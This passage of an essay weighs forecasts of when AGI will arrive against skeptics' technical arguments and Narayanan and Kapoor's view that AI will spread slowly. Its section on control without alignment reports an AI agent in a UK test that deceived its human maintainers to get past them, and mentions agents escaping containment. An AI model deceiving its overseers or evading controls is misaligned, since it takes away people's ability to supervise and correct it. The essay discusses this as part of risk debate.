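By August they preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present speedup at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speedup of an automated coder at 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The weak point is the starting speedup. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by about a year, so the forecast depends more on whether the doubling continues than on the present speedup. With other evidence taken into account,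 the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

Less than three months later, the authors revised their forecasts again. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group's main reason was METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance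 of an effect this large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Third author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Larsen, 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Larsen, 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead, January 2029 |
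| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Halstead, 2027 |

The November forecast also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a milestone close to strong AGI, will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo has roughly returned to his April 2025 view, while Lifland has moved his estimate several years earlier.

They wrote the November update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modeling errors. It depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model, limited to cases that matched the new estimate, gave February 2027. A model that needs this much correction within three months is not precise enough to pick out a year, which was part of titotal's complaint. But AI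 research had sped up more than the forecasters expected, which favors the second premise.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it favors that premise on 27 November, in Patel. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expected this to lead to rapid acceleration. He said misaligned AIs would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, though he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then. Erdil gave the runaway loop a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate and was struck by how much they agreed on, including that a 20% chance was high enough for governments to need a plan.

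## The case that current methods will not reach AGI soon

The first premise of the case for early AGI is that scaling and better training will keep producing progress, and skeptics mostly accept that this has held so far. They argue that this progress will stop short of AGI because LLMs lack something that more computing power and data will not supply. Marcus, LeCun and Mitchell were making versions of this argument in 2023. Another version comes from François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras and later co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles. The four disagree about what is missing, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

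### Marcus: failure outside the training data

Marcus told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that his view goes back to an experiment from 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training data had no examples of a final 1, and the networks did not learn to copy it. A person would have noticed that the rule was to copy the input and applied it to any number.

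Marcus distinguishes interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them. He thinks neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, and that LLMs have the same problem. Their training data covers so much that most questions fall close to something in it, which would explain why they usually do well but make what he calls "boneheaded mistakes" on a slightly altered puzzle.

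His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. In a rule such as y = x, the symbol x stands for any number, so the rule works for odd numbers even if nobody has tried one. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) give the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems using a language model that suggests quick, intuitive ideas and a symbolic engine that makes the deductions. Belle and Marcus consider such combinations probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient.

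In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports an experiment at Tufts University that fits his argument. Timothy Duggan and colleagues gave robot-control models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack must be moved one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen, it succeeded 78% of the time, while both neural models failed. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. But it contained a planner built for such tasks, and Marcus admits that a general system would have to work out for itself what each new problem needs. Combining neural and symbolic methods in one all-purpose system is hard, and the computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that it means designing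 a "two-headed beast".

The best reply to Marcus is that symbols may appear inside a neural network without anyone putting them there. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the insides of language models as they completed abstract patterns. It found components that turn particular words into something like variables, and others that then work on those variables. This conflicts with Marcus's claim in a 2001 book that networks need symbolic machinery built in. However, the variables kept traces of the words they stood for, which might explain why a model's reasoning can change with the subject matter even when the logic is the same. Marcus could fairly take this as partial support for his view, since a fully symbolic rule would work the same way whatever words it was applied to.

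Another difficulty is what Marcus counts as neurosymbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and credited its success to the symbolic part. He wrote that its core is largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He also counts any LLM that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote that people dispute whether access to a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as access to a dedicated logic solver, but they don't discuss it further.

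That footnote is crucial for timelines. If running code counts as neurosymbolic, the leading companies have been building neurosymbolic systems for years, and the need for symbols is no reason to expect AGI to arrive late. If it doesn't count, Claude Code is poor evidence for Marcus's view. Even if he is right about which components AGI needs, he may be wrong about how long it takes to combine them.

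### LeCun: no model of the physical world

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to build an alternative to LLMs. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said that Meta's leaders had backed his research, but that the company had focused on catching up on LLMs because it believed scale alone would produce human-level AI. He disagrees because LLMs learn to predict text, and text leaves out most of what people know about the world.

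He wants to build a world model, a system that predicts the state of the world after a given action. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that such a system can plan by predicting where several sequences of actions would lead and choosing the one that comes closest to its goal. A robot with a good world model does not have to push a cup off a table to learn that the cup will fall.

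The training data would be video, images, sound and scientific measurements, which are harder to predict than text. An LLM can give a probability to every word that might come next, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's designs therefore predict a simplified description of the scene and ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2023 he told Griffiths that nobody had built the design these are based on.

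The comparison with a four-year-old rests on some arithmetic that LeCun often presents. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A large LLM trains on perhaps 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about three bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has taken in slightly more data than that through the eyes alone.

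The calculation shows how much data text leaves out, but it is weak evidence of how much of that data intelligence requires. Most of what the eye sends is repetition, since one moment looks much like the last. People blind from birth develop ordinary intelligence while taking in a small fraction as much data. Companies now also train their main models on images and sound, so the contrast between what people and models learn from is less sharp than it was in 2023.

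A stronger reply is that if AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work, much of that work takes place on a computer, and a system could do it without knowing how a cup falls. The feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects needs only programming and AI research. LeCun's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in robotics than in software. He would answer that any planning requires a model of what one's actions will do. That seems right, but a programming agent can learn what its actions do by running the code, and companies already train agents this way.

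World models have had some early success. According to The Next Web, LeCun says AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun has a further argument, which concerns the way LLMs write. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose every step has the same probability e of taking the answer off course, and that nothing ever brings it back. The chance that an answer of n steps is fully right is then

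P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If an LLM gets an average of one step in a hundred wrong, a 100-step answer will be fully right 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer about 0.004% of the time. The chance of making no errors falls to about half after only 69 steps. On this reasoning, an LLM could write a good paragraph but never carry out a long project.

The formula is correct, but real answers may not satisfy its assumptions. One assumption is that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, a model may understand one task and misunderstand another, which would concentrate its errors in the second. Suppose it never errs on 90% of tasks and errs at one step in ten on the rest. Its average error rate is one in a hundred steps, and it gets about 90% of 1,000-step answers fully right. If its errors were independent at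 the same average rate, it would almost never get one fully right.

The other assumption is that errors stay uncorrected. If a model catches a share c of its mistakes and repairs them, the rate that matters is e × (1 − c):

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Remaining error rate per step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
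| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |

Since 2024, companies have trained models to check and correct much of their own work. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and training rewards it when the final answer is right. Going back over a step, noticing a contradiction and starting again make a right answer more likely, so the training encourages those habits. The model still writes one token at a time, but it can now correct a mistake later in its reasoning.

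Models can miss errors when they check each other's work. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument from one model to two or three others and asking them to find what is wrong with it. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Two checkers that each miss one mistake in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their errors were independent, but still one in ten if they both missed the same mistakes.

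Errors do not accumulate when a checker rejects every false step. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and is written in the language of Lean, a program that checks each logical step. If one line in a hundred had contained an uncorrected error, the chance of a correct proof would have been practically zero. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that such checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else. He is right that no equivalent program exists for running a business. LeCun's calculation therefore still applies to long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice, but it does not establish a general limit on LLMs.

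### Mitchell: performance mistaken for understanding

Mitchell argues that people can misjudge AI by expecting its abilities to go together as they do in humans. We can reasonably assume that a person who passes a bar exam can also read a contract and follow a conversation, but a machine may pass the same exam in some other way and lack those abilities. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed part of the confusion on the names researchers give to tests. When a program scores well on a test called "reading comprehension", reporters write that computers can now read.

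Mitchell has tested the idea with simple analogies. If abc changes to abd, for example, most people say that ijk should change to ijl. She and Martha Lewis gave such puzzles to people and to GPT models, then repeated them with the alphabet in a new, invented order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, as one would expect if they had relied on familiar sequences instead of the concept of a successor. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require careful counting along an unfamiliar list, which LLMs of the time were bad at, and that GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code. Both findings can be true, and they show how hard it is to tell whether a model lacks a concept or has trouble with the counting needed to apply it.

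Risk researchers answer more broadly that understanding may not matter. An AI that does an accountant's work puts accountants out of a job whether or not it understands money. Bengio's argument about danger likewise depends only on a system pursuing its goals competently. Mitchell's argument is still useful as a warning about prediction. If a system succeeds through a shortcut, its score is a poor guide to how it will do when conditions change, and someone who extrapolates from the score will expect AGI too soon.

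It is less clear what evidence would satisfy her. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has the same complaint about skeptics in general. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago even his most cautious colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped their containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, he writes, and skeptics simply name some later achievement and promise to reconsider then. The complaint is fair to make of anyone who rejects every test after a machine passes it, but it applies less to skeptics who set a test in advance. Marcus proposed one in 2014, which requires an AI to watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do, and Chollet has built several.

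### Chollet: intelligence as the efficiency of learning

Chollet set out his position in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Imagine two programs that play chess equally well, one after 10 million practice games and the other after 100. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. His formal measure is complicated, but the main idea is roughly

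intelligence ≈ (skill reached × novelty of the tasks) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over a wide range of tasks. More training data can increase the skill on top, but it also increases the experience underneath. A company could therefore keep improving its models' scores for years without making them more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* that the enthusiasm for larger models blurred this line between memorized skill and general intelligence. In the summary of a 2025 talk, Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that training on huge amounts of data had "plateaued on true generalization".

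His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure the difference. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old ones helps little. After an OpenAI reasoning model did well on that version, Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing meant a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and was no longer relying purely on memorized skill. He added that passing showed rather little about how close the system was to human intelligence.

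The usual objection is that inefficient learning may be good enough. Every accountant has to learn accounting separately, but a company can train a model once, at enormous cost, and then run millions of copies. If most jobs consist largely of tasks that somebody has done before, a system that learned all of them inefficiently could do most of the economy's cognitive work while scoring poorly on Chollet's measure. It would count as AGI by some looser definitions but not by his.

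Chollet's definition matters more for work that consists of new problems, such as original research, because the training data contains no close examples and a system that needs thousands of them will fail. But LLMs can also learn efficiently within a single conversation, sometimes from two or three examples. How far that ability extends is probably the part of Chollet's argument that future tests can best settle.

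### What they say about dates

Marcus makes the firmest prediction, that AGI will not arrive in 2027. He called it his number one prediction at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai in December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The news agency describes AGI as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at a human level. A year earlier, Marcus had made the same prediction for both 2026 and 2027.

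Marcus's prediction conflicts less with risk researchers' forecasts than it might seem to. Even the AI 2027 team's November forecast left a substantial chance that he would be right. His prediction rules out only one year, so it is also compatible with AGI in 2029. He has also been tentative about the technology. After OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have no use outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

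LeCun's prediction is more about methods than dates. In *AI for the Real World*, he was asked in 2026 whether present models would lead to human-level intelligence, and he told Gamble, whose firm has invested in LeCun's company, AMI Labs, "Absolutely no". He has also long argued that human intelligence is itself specialized, and in July 2026 he again attacked the word "general" in AGI. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and FutureSearch notes that he has suggested it may have no product for about five years. That would put its first product around 2031, and human-level AI presumably later.

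Mitchell said in 2023 that she did not expect human-level machines in the near future, but her argument gives no way to calculate when they will arrive. It mainly implies that people who predict a date should be less confident in it.

Chollet's estimate has changed the most. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He argued that LLMs had drawn attention away from other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. Yet in 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his timeline from about ten years to about five. His March 2026 interview on the podcast Lightcone (2026) includes a segment titled "AGI by 2030?", but according to the program's description, he also explains why general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach.

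A date around 2030 is close to Lifland's August median for an automated coder. So someone can believe that LLMs alone are a dead end and still expect AGI within a few years, because researchers may find the missing part quickly. An argument for a late date also has to show that the missing part is hard to find, and none of the four technical arguments does.

### Where the skeptics disagree with one another

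They disagree on what to build instead. Marcus wants explicit symbols and rules, whereas LeCun wants a network to learn its own picture of the world from video and has little interest in adding symbolic machinery by hand. Chollet, who is closer to Marcus, favors systems that solve a new problem by writing a small program for it, with a neural network guiding the search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives this approach some support, since its symbolic solver and a neural one did better together on Chollet's puzzles than either did alone. If LeCun is right, much of that work is unnecessary, so the four cannot be counted as supporters of a single position.

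They are further apart on danger. Marcus thinks the defect that keeps LLMs from becoming AGI also makes them unsafe, because a system that cannot reliably follow an abstract principle cannot reliably follow the instruction not to lie. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said "you can't really align them". In September 2026 he responded to an AI insider named Coxon, who had warned of the risk of human extinction. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but he called the account of how two leading laboratories think "disconcerting (and plausible)", in a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

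LeCun also considered LLMs unsafe in 2023 but expected engineers to replace them. Mitchell thought the existential risk was negligible. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an explosion of self-improving intelligence was implausible because what a mind can achieve depends on its surroundings and the rest of civilization as well as its own power. He was objecting to the second premise, the runaway loop, and could still object to it even if AGI arrived in 2030.

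Their views on regulation follow from this. In Dubai, Marcus called for an international regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. The regulator would weigh the benefits and risks of AI, and common rules would keep companies from moving to countries with looser ones. He said Sam Altman should not decide whether a new OpenAI model is safe. LeCun has long held that governments should regulate products that use AI but not research, because he thinks limits on research would slow the work that makes AI safe.

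Marcus's position is coherent only if AGI's late arrival would not remove the danger, and risk researchers agree with him that it would not. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) accept that current methods may not scale to AGI, but they argue that making AI safe could take even longer than building it, in which case safety work would need the extra years and should not be put off. LeCun can reject that conclusion only because he expects the new systems to be safe by design, and his own new system is still several years from being a product.

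## The case that powerful AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change even if AI keeps improving fast. Their argument doesn't depend on what LLMs cannot do, as those of Marcus, LeCun, Mitchell and Chollet do. They think AI will take decades to transform the economy, because much has to happen after a laboratory builds a capable model before the rest of society can make full use of it. They set out this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, about two weeks after AI 2027 appeared.

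By "normal" technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will spread much as earlier tools did. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities, which makes it hard to compare with Kokotajlo's forecasts. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They also decline to predict very far ahead, which they compare to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

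### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the theory of how innovations spread and divide AI progress into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into use, and they separate early adoption by individuals from the slower adaptation of organizations and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage with its own kind of evidence.

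| Stage | What happens | Evidence of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers improve methods and models | Benchmarks | Good new methods are hard to find |
| Innovation | Companies build products | Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool helps people with a task | Products have to be reliable, and some lessons come only from use |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Surveys | Skills and habits change slowly |
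| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and business models change | Economic statistics | Many people have to agree and act together |

Benchmarks cover only the top row, so a forecast that goes straight from a test score to mass unemployment leaves out three stages.

The second row depends on the difference between capability, meaning what a system can do, and reliability, meaning how consistently it does it. Suppose an AI books 98 trips out of 100 correctly. The task would look nearly solved on a benchmark, but a company that books 1,000 trips a week would get about 20 of them wrong. It would have to check all 1,000 to find those errors, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

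Narayanan uses self-driving cars to show how long reliability can take. Companies needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but could expand their use on those roads only as the cars became safer. He argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and will have to learn more by doing, which would slow other products in the same way.

He also thinks that adoption figures sound more impressive than they are. According to his slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a range that follows if AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it.

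### How factories learned to use electricity

American factories are the standard example of slow third and fourth stages. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman in an interview in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that companies began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only 30 or 40 years later.

Before electricity, a factory's steam engine turned overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. The blog post *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes how factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. They left the shafts, belts, and machines in place, and productivity hardly changed. The gains came when owners gave every machine its own small motor, an arrangement known as unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work required instead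 of along a shaft, and switch off the ones they were not using. This required them to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

Steam was also slow to produce gains. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its nineteenth-century gains came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

These cases are good evidence that a powerful technology can be widely available for decades before it brings much benefit, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Office software does not require a new building, and AI might help with its own introduction, whereas an electric motor could not help its owner redesign the factory. Risk researchers go further, arguing that a system as adaptable as a good employee would fit into an existing workplace much as a new employee does, so the company would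 have little to reorganize.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the fourth premise of the case for danger, that people could not correct a very capable system with the wrong goals. They believe people can control such systems without first solving the alignment problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that alignment can't be relied on to prevent misuse. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's employees, the same text could serve an honest campaign or a fraud, and even a model with good values can't distinguish the two from the request. Access to a lot of personal information about the user would make this easier, but it would also create a new security risk. They don't oppose training models to behave well, but they want the main defenses against misuse to be outside the model, for example in the filters that catch fraudulent email.

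To limit the harm from a system that goes wrong by itself, Narayanan and Kapoor propose methods that engineers already use. One is least privilege, a rule from computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires. Others include audits, constant monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it behaves abnormally. None of these requires anyone to know the system's goals. An accounting agent with bad goals cannot empty a bank account that it has no permission to use. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

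*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, disputes this, along with the claims about slow diffusion and speed limits. A clever enough system may get around the controls. The agent in the UK test that Christiano described got past human maintainers by deceiving them, so supervision that depends on people noticing deception can already fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that tighter permissions would have stopped the agent. But an agent with few permissions is less useful, so companies will be tempted to grant more.

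### What they have said since

Interest in the essay grew after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. The following month, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that these new readers had probably misunderstood the essay. The pair had predicted slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

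This is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test. They acknowledged that many readers found it "almost tautological". When the AI 2027 team asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025, and they would not describe 2035 or 2045. They did make firmer predictions about two tasks, saying AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. More computing power helps win at chess, but they thought good forecasters were already close to the limit of what the available evidence allows.

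Much of the guide is about the difference between deployment, when a company makes a feature available, and diffusion, when people use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

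The first of these examples also partly weakens their argument. As they mention, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Some barriers to diffusion are evidently bad product design, which a company can fix in a day. Their example of American air traffic control is stronger, because the system still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay does obvious harm.

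In the guide they argued that their main thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power are outside the system. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan gave this condition much more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), a keynote on 9 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, though he said he was not losing sleep over it. He and Kokotajlo therefore largely agree about which development would prove the framework wrong.

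### The test in programming

Narayanan also told the conference that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the problem of adapting to AI. Programming is the best available test of his argument, because adoption has gone furthest there and programmers leave a dated record of almost everything they do.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code. They used Microsoft's records and traces in the code to see when each developer first used an AI tool. They matched each one with a developer who had been about equally active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

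They compared three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. With all three, output rose by very different amounts depending on where they measured it:

| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
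| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The figure for commits is the 180% increase that news reports usually quote, and the last row is a rise of only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and that human work, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. In their model, if the amount of code became infinite while human effort at the next stage stayed the same, output there would be at most

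(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

times what it was before. Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26%. Even if θ is 0.9, output only slightly more than doubles.

They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The data could not show whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

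The study has several limits. It covers only public projects, and developers chose when to adopt. The figure for releases comes from a minority of developers, since most had made none in the weeks before adoption. A release with ten new features also counts the same as a release with one. An earlier study by Daniotti and colleagues, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), used a different method and estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised the quantity of code that developers contributed by only 3.6%.

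In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software business told its engineers that they had a year to double the number of pull requests they completed, and could use as much AI as they wanted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the order, output per developer was 2.09 times the earlier level.

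To estimate how much of this increase AI had caused, they compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09. Pull requests had also grown larger, which suggests that developers were not just splitting up their work to meet the target.

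Adoption raised output by 44% in newer parts of the company's code but by only 12% in parts dating from before 2022, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the company coped by having AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, but that is a crude measure of quality. He and colleagues warn that the company was an unusually favorable place for AI, that the tools were not assigned at random, and that some other ways of calculating the effect gave much smaller results.

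Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that both studies show their mechanism at work. Finished software increased far less than coding speed, and even an enthusiastic company with no spending limit needed most of a year and a new way of reviewing code, just as factories had needed a new layout for electricity. But ten months is far shorter than the 30 or 40 years that electricity took, and the company dealt with the bottleneck in human review largely by automating it. Demirer's limit on the gains also disappears if AI takes over the later stages of software production. The fall in human review is a problem for the argument about control, because people supervised AI less closely as it did more of the work.

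Neither study settles how fast AI research itself can go. The loop Kokotajlo expects needs adoption only inside a few AI companies, which have strong reasons to reorganize quickly. Hospitals and law firms could lag years behind without slowing the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research will itself run short of things found only outside the laboratory, such as experience from real use.

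### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find hardly any, which led to the joint essay that Asterisk published that November.

The AI 2027 team conceded that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived or came close. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in turn that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all and their framework would have failed.

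They all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. They thought AI might beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

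They disagreed about what would come after that. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They did not believe that a laboratory could produce strong AGI just by scaling LLMs, because a system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could learn. AI 2027 predicted that companies would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, and that controls other than alignment would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

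Some of the shared expectations can already be checked. By the end of 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, roughly as both sides had thought possible. The expectation about science was wrong in at least one field, mathematics, where AI systems produced hundreds of new results in the autumn of 2026. The AI 2027 forecasts for strong AGI also moved away from the shared view, becoming much earlier again during 2026. People still do most jobs, as everyone had expected.

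Both sides underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries, but their expectations for the wider economy have held up better so far. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and diffusion. Fast progress is easier in mathematics because a system can test its ideas without a laboratory, customers or anyone's permission. But Narayanan and Kapoor also signed the prediction, and its failure suggests that AI can get further without experience of the outside world than they believed.

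### Erdil and Barnett: three decades or one

The transformation could also be slow because the capabilities themselves will take a long time to develop, as Erdil argued in early 2025 on a podcast with Matthew Barnett, his colleague at the research group Epoch AI. They discussed when the American economy would grow by more than 5% a year for several years running, which would require both capable AI and its widespread use. Erdil's median estimate was around 2055 to 2060, while Barnett's was around 2035 to 2040.

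Barnett pointed out that AI had become capable at games, language and then mathematics, each time after researchers found the right approach and enough computing power. He thought only one or two large gaps might remain, mainly agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adjust it when things change. He thought large-scale reinforcement learning might close that gap within years.

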